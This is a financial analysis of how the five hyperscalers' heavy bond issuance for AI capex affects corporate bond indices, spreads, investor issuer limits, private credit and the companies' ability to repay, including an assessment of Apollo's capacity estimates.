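Cortese and colleagues think the index weights understate the risk, because many other borrowers depend on the hyperscalers' spending. Apollo's white paper describes a portfolio with bonds from an online advertising company, a chipmaker, a network operator and a landlord with data centres as a "single macro trade on AI", though an investor might see four separate industries. The paper also applies the argument to property loans and asset-backed debt that finance buildings AI companies have already agreed to lease.

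The bond index contains a lot of this indirect exposure. Utilities are borrowing to supply data centres with power, and the market value of their bonds in Bloomberg's index grew by 20.7% between the end of 2024 and August 2026, twice as fast as the index. Invesco's Matt Brill says AI spending also supports banks and industrial companies. He told *Chief Investment Officer* that nobody really knows what these sectors' credit would look like without it.

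But the borrowers in this "single trade" would not all lose from the same event. If the hyperscalers cut their capex, chipmakers and utilities would lose business they had counted on, but the hyperscalers would have more cash and fewer bonds to sell, so their bonds could easily rise. Cortese and colleagues think that if AI earned more than expected, the hyperscalers would respond with another large increase in capex and borrowing. That would put more pressure on bond prices, though the hyperscalers' shares would presumably rise on the same news. A portfolio of hyperscaler and utility bonds is therefore more diversified than it looks in Apollo's description, at least while the hyperscalers can pay their debts without AI revenue.

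Prices in 2026 don't look like those of a single trade either. Queen described a gap between hyperscaler spreads and most others, and by mid-September the cost of insuring hyperscaler debt against default had also risen while the cost for banks held steady. An analysis in Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that hyperscalers' euro bonds had been less volatile than the same companies' dollar bonds. The companies' ability to repay is the same in both currencies, so the difference points to the much larger supply of dollar bonds. These prices are only weak evidence against Apollo's view, because they come from a year of rising capex and Apollo is worried about what happens when capex falls.

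### Whether the bonds fall with the shares

A second worry is that AI debt will make corporate bonds behave more like shares. Bonds are supposed to hold up better because shareholders take losses first. If investors decide that Alphabet's data centres will earn half what they had hoped, its shares should fall sharply, but the company would probably still have plenty of money to pay interest. John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson told City AM that an AI collapse would be bad for the companies' shares but that their credit would likely remain very solid.

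In *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?*, the index and data provider MSCI makes one of the few attempts to measure the link between share prices and credit spreads. The correlation between the two rose sharply from 21 July, during a sell-off in AI shares, including for highly rated companies. MSCI suggests that investors were paying closer attention to AI across all kinds of assets. But the spreads themselves had reacted only modestly.

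These two findings are compatible because correlation measures how consistently two prices move together, not how far. Suppose a company's spread widens by 5 basis points every time its shares fall 10%. The correlation is nearly perfect, but a bond with a duration of 8.4 loses only 0.4% each time. An investor who wanted protection from a fall in AI shares would still have most of it. A few weeks of data from one sell-off can't show whether this would hold in a worse one.

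Kassam raises a related concern about the common portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Shares and bonds have increasingly moved in the same direction since inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, so bonds now offset less of a fall in shares. That change began years before the hyperscalers' heavy borrowing and also affects government bonds, so AI debt can't be its main cause.

AI debt also adds little to such a portfolio's total exposure to AI. If someone puts $60 into the S&P 500 and $40 into the corporate bond index, about $17 goes into the shares of the seven AI companies and about $2 into hyperscaler bonds. If the $40 goes into the broader Aggregate index instead, about 50 cents goes into hyperscaler bonds. The shares are therefore the larger concern for anyone worried about having too much money in AI.

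To diversify, Cortese and colleagues at Apollo recommend buying European private credit and sports financing. Slok repeated the advice in August and added hybrid credit. Apollo has an interest in selling private credit. Its warnings about hidden AI exposure may still be right, but they would be more convincing if Apollo supported them with measured correlations.

### How little the average bond has changed

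Index publishers are much less concerned. Bloomberg's Nick Gendron told Chief Investment Officer that AI borrowing had barely affected the duration, average maturity or yield of the US corporate index. Without the five hyperscalers, the index's duration would be about 6.3 instead of 6.4.

Preston Peacock, head of ICE Data Indices, said the figures were "far from levels" that would make people rethink how they invest in corporate bonds. He was referring to an index of corporate bonds worldwide, including junk bonds. All technology companies together make up about 4.5% of it, a share that is bound to be low in such a broad index. In ICE's US investment-grade index, the five hyperscalers alone have about the same weight. Both publishers earn money from the indices they are defending.

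A small effect on averages can still matter for returns. The Advisor Perspectives analysis finds that the hyperscalers are now large enough to influence the return on the dollar investment-grade index and widen the differences between individual bonds. On the figures above, a half-point rise in their spreads would lower the index's value by about 0.2%. Gendron is right about what the typical bond looks like, but index fund investors would notice that loss in a year when spreads paid them less than 1%.

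Russell Investments (2025) expected heavy borrowing by large technology companies to tilt corporate bond indices towards higher-quality credit, even as concentration increased. Nathaniel Rosenbaum, a strategist at JPMorgan, told City AM that the borrowing was "a net positive" for credit quality.

Four of the five hyperscalers are rated higher than the average bond in the index, which is on the border between A- and BBB+. Microsoft is rated AAA and three others are in the AA range. The exception is Oracle, which S&P cut to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, in July 2026. Counting each rating step as one point, a rise in the hyperscalers' combined weight from 3.0% to 9.4% would lift the index's average rating by only about a quarter of a step. Ratings also measure each company's likelihood of repaying separately, so the average doesn't reflect the risk of owning a lot of debt from companies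 that may all run into trouble together.

### Indices that limit each issuer

Investors who want a less concentrated index fund can choose one that tracks an index with an issuer cap. Versey recommends two remedies, issuer caps and active management. The iBoxx USD Liquid Investment Grade index limits each issuer to 3%, while the broader iBoxx USD Corporates index has no limit, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *iBoxx Liquid Indices* (2026). MSCI also applies a 3% cap in some of its corporate bond indices.

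The index publisher first weights all issuers by market value. If one issuer has 5% of the index and the cap is 3%, the publisher cuts it to 3% and divides the other two points among the remaining issuers in proportion to their size, which multiplies each of their weights by 97/95. An issuer that had 2.95% now has 3.01%, so the publisher cuts it too, and repeats the process until no issuer is above the cap. Once a company reaches the cap, a fund tracking the index no longer has to increase the company's share of its holdings when the company borrows more.

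A 3% cap on each issuer would have no effect on the broad index even if Apollo's forecast came true. The largest weight in Apollo's January table is JPMorgan's 1.8%, and the newer capex forecasts put Amazon first at 2.2%. Amazon would reach 3% only if each of the five hyperscalers paid for about 30% of its capex with index bonds. An issuer would reach the cap sooner in a narrower index, where fewer issuers share the weight. Even with the cap, the five hyperscalers could together make up 15% of the index, at 3% each.

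Under the newer capex forecasts, a 1% cap would reduce the hyperscalers' share of the index from 9.4% to 5%. It would also reduce the weights of the six largest US banks. The freed weight would go to smaller borrowers, which on average have lower ratings than Alphabet or Microsoft. Investors would depend less on a few companies but own somewhat weaker credit. Their exposure to AI might not fall much, because some of the money would go to utilities and chipmakers.

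An index that excluded AI borrowers would deal with this more directly, but no major publisher appears to offer one for investment-grade bonds. Such an index would be hard to define, because leaving out the five hyperscalers would remove about 5% of the market, while leaving out every borrower JPMorgan counts would remove about 15%, including companies for which AI is only part of the business. VettaFi (2026), an American index provider, instead publishes an AI Hyperscaler Bond Index for investors who want more of this debt than ordinary indices give them. Its rules date from February 2026, and it contains only dollar bonds from leading cloud companies.

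## How much of this debt investors will buy, and at what price

The hyperscalers can still sell very large amounts of bonds, but most of them now pay a higher spread than other companies with similar ratings. Many investors limit how much they hold of any one company's debt, however safe it is, and some are getting close to those limits. Apollo estimates that public investors can absorb less than $1 trillion of additional AI debt through 2030. The estimate is plausible, but it depends heavily on the limits investors set, and Apollo earns money from the private loans it recommends as the alternative.

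### Who buys the bonds, and why they set limits

Insurers, pension funds, bond funds and foreign investors own most US investment-grade bonds. A life insurer that has promised customers an income for 30 years buys long-term bonds so that money arrives when it has to pay. Pension funds buy them for the same reason. Savers can usually withdraw from bond funds on any day, so these funds care more about being able to sell quickly.

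These investors all spread their money across many issuers, because a bondholder can at best collect the interest and face value, and can lose far more than that gain. If an issuer that makes up 2% of a portfolio defaults and bondholders recover 40 cents on the dollar, the portfolio loses 1.2%. That is more than the index pays over Treasuries in a year at 2026 spreads. If the issuer makes up only 0.5% of the portfolio, the loss is 0.3%.

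The law limits how much of one issuer's debt some investors can hold. A US mutual fund that describes itself as diversified can put no more than 5% of its assets into one issuer, though the limit applies to only three quarters of its assets. Retail funds in the EU can generally put up to 5% into one issuer, or 10% if their holdings above 5% total no more than 40% of the fund. The state regulators' model law lets US life insurers put up to 3% of their assets into one company, counting debt the company guarantees as well as debt it issues. States have adopted their own versions of it.

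A fund that matched the index would be far below these limits, since Amazon's weight was 1.4% in August 2026. But investors' own limits are usually tighter than the legal ones, and investors who buy mostly long bonds hold proportionally more hyperscaler debt than the index. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, told Reuters that some institutions were nearing their limits once they included debt from related structures, such as data-centre vehicles that a technology company supports (Chavez-Dreyfuss (2026), in *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*). Moran gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how many investors this affects.

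An investor can reach its limit on a company's debt even when the company is financially sound. Suppose an insurer with $50 billion of assets limits its holdings of debt from any one company with Meta's rating to 1% of those assets, or $500 million. It owns $350 million of Meta's bonds and $100 million of the Beignet debt that Meta supports. Its risk managers count both toward the Meta limit, which leaves room for $50 million. Meta then announces a $25 billion bond sale. The portfolio manager likes the price and wants $150 million, but can buy only $50 million. A higher spread wouldn't allow the manager to buy more unless the insurer also raised its limit.

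The limit grows only as fast as the insurer's assets. If they grow by 5% a year, the insurer can hold $608 million of Meta-related debt after four years. Under Apollo's January rule, Meta's bonds in the index nearly triple over that time, from $57 billion to $166 billion. To keep owning the same fraction of them, the insurer would need about $1 billion of Meta bonds, but it would have room for only half of that, so other investors would have to buy the rest.

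### Apollo's estimate of what the public market can absorb

Apollo's Slok (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Expanding the Role of Private IG*, estimates that AI companies could support more than $2 trillion of additional investment-grade debt, but that public markets may be able to absorb less than $1 trillion of it through 2030 because of "concentration and ratings constraints". Slok expects more than $1 trillion to move to private lenders. Apollo's *2026 Midyear Credit Outlook* (2026) also lists private investment-grade credit as essential to closing the funding gap.

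The $2 trillion looks reasonable if earnings grow as expected. Brill cites projections that the hyperscalers' EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, to 2.2 times its 2026 level. That growth would let them carry much more debt without becoming weaker borrowers.

The $1 trillion is harder to assess because Slok names the two constraints but gives no limit per issuer. It can be compared with Apollo's estimate, from the same month, that the five hyperscalers could approach 10% of the index by 2030. If, as before, the index was $9.5 trillion in December 2025 and everyone else's bonds grow 5% a year, the five companies' 4.8% share in August 2026 was worth about $480 billion. A 10% share at the end of 2030 would be worth about $1.31 trillion, an increase of $830 billion. With Bloomberg's smaller index of $7.5 trillion, the increase would be about $620 billion.

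Both results are below $1 trillion, so Apollo's two estimates are consistent. But the 10% covers only five companies, while the $1 trillion covers the whole AI sector. That leaves only $170 billion to $380 billion for chipmakers, data-centre developers and other AI borrowers over more than four years. Atkins reports that Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in 2026 alone.

A combined share of 10% is an average of 2% for each of the five hyperscalers. The table shows how much more they could borrow by the end of 2030, given the larger index, if investors as a group stopped buying at other average shares.

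| Average share per hyperscaler | Combined share | Additional bonds, August 2026 to end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | $140bn |
| 2% | 10% | $830bn |
| 3% | 15% | $1,600bn |

The estimate is therefore very sensitive to an assumption that Slok doesn't state. If each of the five companies had a 3% weight, the cap in some iBoxx and MSCI indices, they alone could sell most of the $2 trillion in the public market. According to PE Insights' *Apollo warns AI spending could squeeze investment-grade debt*, Apollo's president, Jim Zelter, thought the hyperscalers might come to account for 10% to 15% of the investment-grade market, presumably by weight. At 15%, the public market would absorb far more than Slok allows. Zelter still expected a funding gap of $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion over five to six years, but he was comparing capex with all the money that public debt and shares would raise.

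If Slok's figure of $1 trillion is right, the market will reach it well before 2030. Goldman Sachs's credit strategists counted 14 AI-related sales of $10 billion or more in the dollar investment-grade market by early November 2026, totaling about $330 billion (*美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026)). At that pace, not counting repayments, $1 trillion would last until early 2029. Sales would continue after that, but investors with room left would ask for higher spreads, and some investors at their limits might raise those limits.

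### How prices changed during 2026

Investors were already demanding a higher return on hyperscaler bonds, relative to safer debt, before 2026. Apollo's chart *Investment grade credit spreads*, which covers bonds with seven to eleven years left, shows that the hyperscalers' spread rose between May 2025 and January 2026, even excluding Oracle, while the spread for industrial companies fell. In December 2025, Meta's 30-year bonds reportedly had a spread of 103 basis points, compared with 76 for the index. Part of that gap may be due to maturity, because investors usually want a higher spread for lending longer. In October 2026, for instance, Microsoft paid a spread of 45 basis points to borrow for five years and 95 to borrow for 30.

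The table tracks the evidence through 2026. The hyperscalers' cover ratios (investor orders divided by the amount sold) come from Apollo (2026), and the September figures from Chavez-Dreyfuss. Microsoft's orders come from Dagens PS's *Storslam för Microsoft* (2026). Goldman's November note is the source for the new-issue concessions, the extra yield a borrower offers on new bonds over the yield on its existing ones.

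| Month | Measure | AI borrowers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Cover ratio | nearly 5 | |
| July | Cover ratio | below 2 | |
| September | Cover ratio | | 4.8 (Aon, an insurance broker) |
| September | Spread | about 115bp | 78bp (whole market) |
| October | Cover ratio | 4.6 (Microsoft) | |
| November | Concession | about 18bp | under 7bp (other borrowers) |

The fall in cover ratios probably overstates the fall in demand. When investors expect a sale to be popular, they order more bonds than they want because they know the banks will give them only part of their order. When a sale looks less popular, they order closer to what they want. Still, a borrower with a ratio below 2 has much less room to cut the spread it pays. A company selling $25 billion of bonds with $125 billion of orders could lose half of those orders by cutting the spread and still have more than twice what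 it needs. If it started with $50 billion of orders, losing half would leave just enough to cover the sale.

Aon received $65 billion of orders for $13.5 billion of bonds in September, which let it cut the spread on its 30-year bonds by 35 basis points during the sale. Microsoft received $115 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds and cut its spreads by up to 30 basis points. Alphabet, by contrast, had to offer a large concession in August, according to BNY research that Chavez-Dreyfuss cites.

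The November concession of 18 basis points was more than double the average of about 8 on AI sales since the start of 2025. This is a small cost for the borrower. On a $25 billion sale it comes to $45 million a year; for comparison, Microsoft plans to spend about $170 billion on capex in its financial year. The concession matters much more to investors who already own the company's bonds. If those bonds fall in price until they yield as much as the new ones, holders lose about 1.5%, given the hyperscalers' average duration of 8.4 years. That is more than the extra yield over Treasuries that they earn in a year at a spread of 115 basis points. Goldman's strategists found that credit investors' returns over Treasuries had dropped to about zero by early November.

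Spreads in the rest of the market barely changed. Brill put the spread on the whole investment-grade market in the high 70s of basis points at the end of November, only slightly above its 2025 low of 72. AI borrowers are a small part of that average, so it understates how much their spreads rose. If they make up 15% of the market, as in JPMorgan's broad count, and trade at 115 basis points while the whole market trades at 78, everyone else trades at about 71, roughly the market's 2025 low.

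High overall yields help explain this. Brill notes that investment-grade yields were near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade, which attracts investors who care more about total income than the spread.

### Why the hyperscalers pay more than everyone else

Investors want a variety of issuers, so each additional Amazon bond is worth less to someone who already owns a lot of Amazon. The price has to fall until investors who own little Amazon debt, or had decided against it, are willing to buy. Investors who reach their limit on Amazon buy bonds from companies like Aon, which keeps those companies' spreads low. If investors treated all highly rated bonds as interchangeable, the five hyperscalers' $208 billion of dollar bonds would instead have raised every company's spread a little.

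The expectation of more supply makes this worse. Chavez-Dreyfuss reports a Goldman forecast that hyperscalers will sell $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, and Goldman had raised the forecast to $440 billion by November. An investor who expects that much supply has good reason to wait for a better price. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management said many investors were keeping money available to buy hyperscaler debt later if spreads widened, and Brill says Invesco is doing the same. As more investors wait, borrowers have to offer wider spreads to sell debt today.

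Surprise bond sales add to the problem. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors said investors can plan for a large borrowing programme if managers explain it in advance, but an unexpected sale a few months after the last one, at a wider spread, undermines their confidence. The credit strategists interviewed for *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) made a similar complaint about poorly signalled borrowing over many years. Better guidance might therefore reduce the companies' borrowing costs, even if they borrow just as much.

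The other possible explanation is that investors think the companies have become riskier. In September, Slok took this view because the cost of insuring their debt against default had risen. He concluded that the market was repricing "hyperscaler credit fundamentals", not just reacting to supply, according to *Chief Investment Officer*. The rise is suggestive, but a large supply of bonds can also raise the price of default insurance. Investors who have reached their limit on Meta may buy insurance to offset some of their exposure, and so may banks left holding unsold bonds.

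Most managers in Chavez-Dreyfuss's article did not expect defaults. Russell Brownback of BlackRock said some AA-rated borrowers were paying spreads closer to those of BBB-rated companies, but attributed this to supply and demand.

Microsoft's sale is some evidence for the supply explanation. The company is as committed to AI spending as the others, yet investors ordered more than four times what it offered. Microsoft had not sold bonds in the US for nine years, so investors had room for more of its debt. Brett Kozlowski of GW&K Investment Management told Bloomberg that the orders probably reflected demand for a different issuer, as well as for very rare long-dated AAA-rated bonds with yields above 6% (Dagens PS). Microsoft's 10-year spread of 65 basis points was lower than the 85 it paid in 2017, although spreads across the market were wider then.

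But Microsoft is also the only one of the five with positive free cash flow, so investors worried about credit risk would prefer it too. Its spreads still widened. Atkins reports that its existing bonds due in 2057 traded at a spread of 74 basis points in the week of the sale, about 15 wider than at the start of October. New bonds of similar length paid a spread of 95 basis points, though the comparison isn't exact because the old bonds pay only 4.5% interest and trade well below face value. Both explanations are probably partly right, because a company that borrows more gives investors more bonds to hold and also becomes somewhat riskier.

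### Whether the borrowing raises Treasury yields

Slok has also argued that corporate borrowing on this scale raises interest rates for the government. In Apollo's *Growing IG Issuance Will Put Upward Pressure on Rates and Credit Spreads* (2026), he writes that Treasury yields rise if investors buy the additional bonds instead of Treasuries, and mortgage spreads rise if they buy them instead of mortgage bonds. Apollo's *$14 Trillion in IG Supply Coming to the Market* (2026) adds up the debt that investors have to buy within about a year: $10 trillion of government debt that needs refinancing, $2 trillion to cover the federal deficit, and about $2 trillion of corporate bonds.

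Total debt issuance is much larger than the amount of new money investors need to find. When the government refinances $10 trillion of debt, the holders of the old debt get $10 trillion back and can use it to buy the new debt. More than half of the corporate bonds also refinance old debt, since Morgan Stanley expected only $1 trillion of net supply in 2026. That leaves roughly $3 trillion of new money for investors to find, and the hyperscalers' dollar bonds are about 7% of that.

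The 10-year Treasury yield rose from about 4.2% at the end of 2025 to about 4.9% in late October 2026, judging by Microsoft's new 10-year bonds, which paid 5.55% at a spread of 65 basis points. By a common rule of thumb, extra government debt equal to 1% of GDP raises long-term rates by two or three basis points. If corporate debt has the same effect, the hyperscalers' $208 billion, about 0.7% of US GDP, would have raised yields by about two basis points. Even the $687 billion of AI-related debt that Goldman's strategists counted worldwide would account for only four to seven basis points of the roughly 70-point rise.

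This calculation may understate the effect on 30-year yields, because the hyperscalers sell so many long bonds. Investors may also be reacting to borrowing they expect in later years. But the federal deficit is nearly ten times as large as the hyperscalers' dollar bond sales, and inflation and Federal Reserve policy also move yields. AI spending could also push rates up by making the economy grow faster, even if the companies paid for everything in cash.

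Slok is probably right about the direction for Treasury yields, but the effect so far looks small. Credit spreads have widened for AI borrowers, as predicted, but not for the market as a whole.

### Borrowing in other currencies

When one group of investors won't buy more of a company's debt, the company can look for another group. The five hyperscalers raised about 28% of their 2026 bond funding in currencies other than the dollar. Amazon and Alphabet had little weight in euro indices until recently, so a euro bond fund may have room for their debt that a US fund lacks. The borrower can exchange the euros for dollars and use a derivative to fix the exchange rate for its future payments.

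Selling bonds in other currencies adds less capacity than it seems to. A global insurer may buy Alphabet's bonds in dollars, euros and sterling, but if it has a single limit for Alphabet, all of them count towards it. The euro market is also smaller than the dollar market, and US big tech companies already sell almost 10% of new non-financial bonds there, so European investors could start asking for higher spreads too.

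### Borrowing from private lenders

The other option is investment-grade private credit, which is not included in the public bond indices. Slok's examples include infrastructure and equipment loans, often with collateral or other protections that ordinary corporate bonds lack.

In a November note, Goldman put private capital funds' assets at $17 trillion, including $4.6 trillion not yet invested. Much of that money presumably belongs to funds that buy companies or property and don't make highly rated loans, so private lenders' recent financing is a better guide to what they will provide. Goldman's strategists counted more than $225 billion of private financing for data centres since the start of 2025, or about $10 billion a month. At that rate, private lenders would provide around $540 billion between August 2026 and the end of 2030, about half of what Slok expects. Goldman's count leaves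 out loans backed by chips, and including them would narrow the gap.

Issuer limits are a more serious problem for Slok's argument. If a private loan relies on Meta's promise to pay, a careful insurer counts it towards its limit for Meta, just as it would a Meta bond. Moran described investors nearing their limits for this reason. Private lending avoids these limits only if it reaches investors who still have room under them, or if the lender can rely on something other than the same five companies, such as a building that another tenant could use. Insurers raise new money by selling annuities, and some of it can go to AI companies. But part of the $1 trillion that Slok expects to move to private lenders would run into the same limits.

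Private money also costs more. Apollo's custom-built financings for large companies typically yield almost three percentage points more than Treasuries. On $10 billion of debt, a company would pay about $300 million a year above the Treasury rate, compared with $115 million on ordinary bonds at the average spread for AI borrowers in September. A hyperscaler might accept the extra cost to keep debt off its balance sheet or protect its rating. Goldman's strategists also warned that private credit's default rate had just reached a record.

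### What Apollo earns from private lending

Apollo makes money when companies borrow privately. It earns fees for arranging loans. Its insurance company, Athene, invests customers' annuity money in those loans and keeps what they earn beyond what it owes the customers. Athene has almost $400 billion of assets and needs a steady supply of highly rated debt. Apollo arranged a record $309 billion of loans in 2025. According to Apollo's *Financing the Digital Infrastructure Surge* (2025), its funds had invested about $38 billion in renewable energy, digital platforms and computing capacity since 2022.

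Several of its deals are in the AI and chip industries:

| Company | Purpose | Amount | Apollo's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom and Anthropic | AI chips | $35bn | Led the loan with Blackstone and Morgan Stanley |
| xAI | Chips | $7bn | Led the loan with others |
| Intel | Chip factory in Ireland | $11.2bn | Bought 49% of the venture that controls the factory |
| Stream Data Centers | Data-centre developer | Not stated | Agreed to buy a majority stake |

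The Broadcom and Anthropic loan in spring 2026 was the largest private credit deal on record. Apollo therefore benefits if borrowers and investors believe the public market can absorb little more debt.

Other firms' evidence supports much of what Apollo has published about public bonds. BNY estimates that hyperscalers sell a third of the longest new bonds, which is not far from Slok's figure of nearly 40% of longer investment-grade supply for AI as a whole. Goldman also found higher concessions on AI debt, though it has its own interest because banks earn fees from selling bonds. Meta seems to share the concern about capacity. It told US regulators that it needed to secure capital before competitors used up the available funding, according to *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积*.

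The $1 trillion ceiling has no comparable support. If the hyperscalers sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027, as Goldman forecasts, and about a quarter are in other currencies, dollar investors will have to buy around $330 billion that year, a third of Slok's limit for the whole AI sector through 2030. If they do so without spreads rising far above the 115 basis points of September 2026, the public market can probably hold more than Apollo thinks.

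## What bondholders' repayment depends on

Most of the hyperscalers owe less than one year's earnings, so AI could disappoint badly and they could still repay their bonds. Oracle is the exception. The main danger to creditors is that the companies keep spending as planned while their cash flow grows much more slowly than analysts expect. Leases and purchase contracts that don't count as debt would make it harder for them to stop spending.

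### Banks, telecoms companies and hyperscalers as debtors

Banks and telecoms groups have steady cash flows, which, according to City AM, have traditionally protected bond investors from swings in technology shares. Hyperscalers earn more and owe less, but their spending depends on one technology, AI.

| | Large bank | Telecoms company | Hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| What pays the interest | Loans, fees and trading | Monthly phone and internet bills | Advertising, cloud services, software, retail |
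| Debt | Very high, including deposits | Roughly 2 to 3 times yearly earnings | Under 1 times yearly earnings for most |
| Who limits borrowing | Regulators and lenders | Lenders and management | Lenders and management |
| Main threat | Bad loans, or a run by depositors | Price wars and expensive takeovers | AI investment that earns too little |

Banks have the thinnest cushion of capital protecting bondholders from losses. If the average large US bank met its 2024 requirements with $101 billion of bonds and $121 billion of capital, a loss equal to 5.4% of its leverage exposure would have used up the capital, and any further losses would have fallen on bondholders. But supervisors examine banks constantly, test whether they could withstand a severe recession, and can stop them from paying dividends.

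A telecoms company has no such supervisor, but its customers pay every month and its earnings change slowly. Its creditors mostly worry about the next big acquisition. If its debt is 2.5 times earnings, a 30% fall in earnings would raise the ratio to about 3.6. That would be uncomfortable, but such a fall is rare for this kind of business.

A hyperscaler with debt of 0.7 times earnings could lose half its earnings and still owe only 1.4 times what remained. Earnings would have to fall by 77% before the ratio reached 3. An investor who swaps a Verizon bond for an Alphabet bond therefore gets much more protection against a fall in earnings, but somewhat less certainty about what the business will look like in 20 years.

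Investors in hyperscaler bonds also have less certainty about how much the borrower will owe later. Verizon already owes so much that it can't easily double its borrowing, but Alphabet can. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson told City AM that Alphabet and Meta could increase their leverage substantially and still have strong balance sheets. This is reassuring about the companies' ability to pay, but someone who buys a bond because the company owes so little has no assurance that its debt will stay low.

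### Debt compared with earnings

Investors usually measure leverage as debt divided by a year's EBITDA. According to the most quoted figures, which Quartz cited in May 2026 from the fund manager M&G Investments, most hyperscalers would have leverage of 0.4 to 0.7 times even after their recent borrowing, compared with just under three times for the US investment-grade market. Since then, Amazon sold bonds in July, Alphabet in August and Meta in November, so the range is probably somewhat low by now.

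Since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion, according to Brill, who describes the increases as nearly matching. They don't have to match for leverage to stay low, because debt is a total and EBITDA is a yearly flow. The companies added $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA. That is far below the market's ratio of almost 3 but above the hyperscalers' own 0.7, so borrowing at this rate raises their average leverage.

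The five companies' ratio of debt to operating cash flow also fell through 2025 and appears to have risen in 2026. BofA estimated, according to Quartz, that their operating cash flow would rise from $378 billion in 2023 to $577 billion in 2025, while their "debt-to-cash ratio" fell from 0.94 to 0.75. This ratio seems to be debt divided by operating cash flow, because 0.75 times $577 billion is $433 billion, close to the $420 billion of debt that Quartz gives for the group. The five sold roughly $289 billion of bonds in 2026, in all currencies, which brings their debt to about $700 billion before repayments. If their 2026 cash flow is about $760 billion, the ratio is back up to 0.9.

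The five hyperscalers can easily afford the interest on their debt. They paid almost $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, according to The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026), which summarises work by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). At that rate, they would pay about $24 billion a year, or about 3% of their operating cash flow.

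This supports the view of JPMorgan's Nathaniel Rosenbaum, who called the borrowing a net positive for the market's credit quality. But he and Lloyd both spoke in January, before the five sold most of their 2026 bonds.

EBITDA also overstates these companies' financial strength more than it does most borrowers', because it leaves out depreciation. If a company buys $100 billion of chips that last five years, it uses up $20 billion of them every year and has to replace them to stay in business, but EBITDA doesn't count that cost. A telecoms company has the same problem, but its cables last for decades. Free cash flow is a better measure for a creditor who worries about AI spending, and the hyperscalers look much weaker on that measure.

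### If cash flow rises half as far

Quartz reports that UBS expected capital spending to take up close to 100% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 40%. Brill expects combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027. He thinks the main credit risk is that the companies build more infrastructure than customers need.

Analysts expect growth to close the gap. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* describes the whole credit case as depending on operating cash flow rising from $600 billion to $2 trillion. A simple calculation can estimate how much a shortfall would weaken that case.

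Suppose the five companies' cash flow grows at a steady rate from $600 billion in 2025 to $2 trillion in 2030, and their capex follows the newer forecasts of $1,131 billion in 2027, $1,190 billion in 2028 and $1,150 billion in 2029. Suppose also that they owe $700 billion at the end of 2026, borrow to cover any shortfall and use any surplus to repay debt. The dates for the cash flow figures are assumed, but the starting figure is close to BofA's $577 billion, and the resulting free cash flow in 2027, minus $160 billion, is not far from Brill's forecast.

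If cash flow rises only half as much as in the consensus forecast, it reaches $818 billion in 2027 and $1.3 trillion in 2030. The companies then have to borrow $313 billion in 2027, $236 billion in 2028 and $36 billion in 2029. The table compares this case with the consensus and with a case in which cash flow stops growing after 2026.

| Operating cash flow | Cash flow in 2029 | Debt at end of 2029 | Debt ÷ cash flow |
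|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to $2tn in 2030 | $1,572bn | $392bn | 0.2 |
| Rises half as far, to $1.3tn | $1,114bn | $1,285bn | 1.2 |
| Stays at its 2026 level | $763bn | $1,881bn | 2.5 |

If growth is half what analysts expect, the companies would have more than three times as much debt as in the consensus case, but they could still service it. Their ratio of debt to EBITDA, the usual measure of leverage, would be below 1.2, since EBITDA is larger than operating cash flow. Dividends of $50 billion a year would add only about 0.1 to the ratio. Apollo is right that how much the companies borrow depends heavily on whether growth meets the consensus, but whether most of them can repay depends on it much less.

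The last row is more worrying, but it assumes the companies would spend almost $3.5 trillion in three years on a technology that was adding nothing to their cash flow. They would probably cut capex long before spending that much, and the ones with the most cash could stop borrowing almost at once. How quickly they could cut depends partly on what they have already promised to rent and buy.

The group totals also obscure large differences between the companies. Microsoft can cover its capex from its own cash, while BofA expected Oracle's free cash flow to stay negative until 2029. Alphabet has no duty to repay Oracle's bonds, so the group's average finances don't protect Oracle's creditors.

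### What an unsecured bond gives its holder

Nearly all the bonds that the hyperscalers sell in their own names are senior and unsecured. The company promises to pay interest on fixed dates and to repay the face value when the bond matures. If it misses a payment and doesn't make it within a short period, holders can demand all their money back. They then have a claim on the company as a whole, which ranks equally with the claims of its other senior unsecured creditors and ahead of its shareholders.

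"Unsecured" means holders have no claim on any particular asset. Someone who buys an Alphabet bond that pays for a data centre can't take over the data centre. This matters most in bankruptcy, because lenders with collateral get the value of that collateral first.

Suppose a failed company has assets worth $60 billion and owes $100 billion, all of it unsecured. Every creditor gets 60 cents on the dollar. If $30 billion of the debt were instead secured on data centres worth $20 billion, those lenders would take the $20 billion and still be owed $10 billion, which would rank alongside the $70 billion of unsecured bonds. The remaining $40 billion of assets would cover half of these claims, so the bondholders would get 50 cents on the dollar. The secured lenders would recover $25 billion in total, or 83 cents on the dollar.

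Investment-grade bonds usually limit secured borrowing, but with generous exceptions. They rarely limit a company's total debt, dividends or capital spending. If Meta doubled its spending on AI and its bonds fell to 80 cents on the dollar, it would not have breached their terms, and holders could only wait or sell. Lenders have accepted these terms from highly rated companies because they trusted the companies' profits.

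Brill writes that credit investors in individual AI projects now want faster repayment of principal, completed buildings instead of construction sites, stronger leases and more collateral. A buyer of ordinary hyperscaler bonds gets none of these protections and relies on the rest of the company instead. That is probably still the better position for a lender to Microsoft or Alphabet, because a claim on all of the company's businesses is worth more than a claim on one building and its ageing chips.

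### Thirty-year bonds and five-year chips

In October 2025 Meta sold 30- and 40-year bonds, and in February 2026 Alphabet sold a 100-year bond, the first from a technology company in decades, according to IESE Insight. AI chips last only a few years before they wear out or newer ones make them uneconomic, but buildings and power connections last much longer.

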